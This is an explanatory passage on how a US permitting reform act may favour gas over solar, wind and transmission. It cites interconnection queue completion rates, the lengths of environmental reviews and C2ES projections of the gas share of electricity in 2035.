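Most of the capacity waiting to connect is clean, as supporters of permitting reform often point out, but those projects are waiting for grid connections, which BAAJA's changes to environmental review do not speed up. Gas plants in the queue have also been more likely to be completed. If the capacity waiting at the end of 2025 were completed at the same rates as requests from 2000 to 2019, developers would build about 70 GW of solar, 43 GW of gas, 37 GW of batteries and 33 GW of wind. Gas would make up nearly a quarter of the capacity built, about twice its share of the queue. If the gas plants ran at 55% of capacity on average, wind at 35% and solar at 25%, gas would generate about 45% of the new electricity.

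Faster permits may mainly help gas, partly because the Interior Department is holding up solar and wind but not gas, and because the act makes it harder for states to block pipelines. Earthjustice praises the grid reforms but warns that the act's deadlines and new rights to sue also speed up fossil fuel projects.

Federal reviews have delayed transmission lines more than pipelines. King and colleagues report that full environmental impact statements since 2010 took a median of 34 months for 53 transmission projects and 15 months for 35 pipelines. If agencies kept to the two-year limit, the median review would be ten months shorter for transmission lines and no shorter for pipelines. New lines also reduce the use of gas plants. C2ES expects gas to supply 36% of US electricity in 2035 with the reforms and 44% without them.

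Gas will probably benefit first, because the act's changes to environmental reviews and lawsuits took effect at signing. Solar and wind could gain more by the late 2030s, but only if FERC finishes its transmission rules, developers build the lines, and the Interior Department approves the projects that need its permission.
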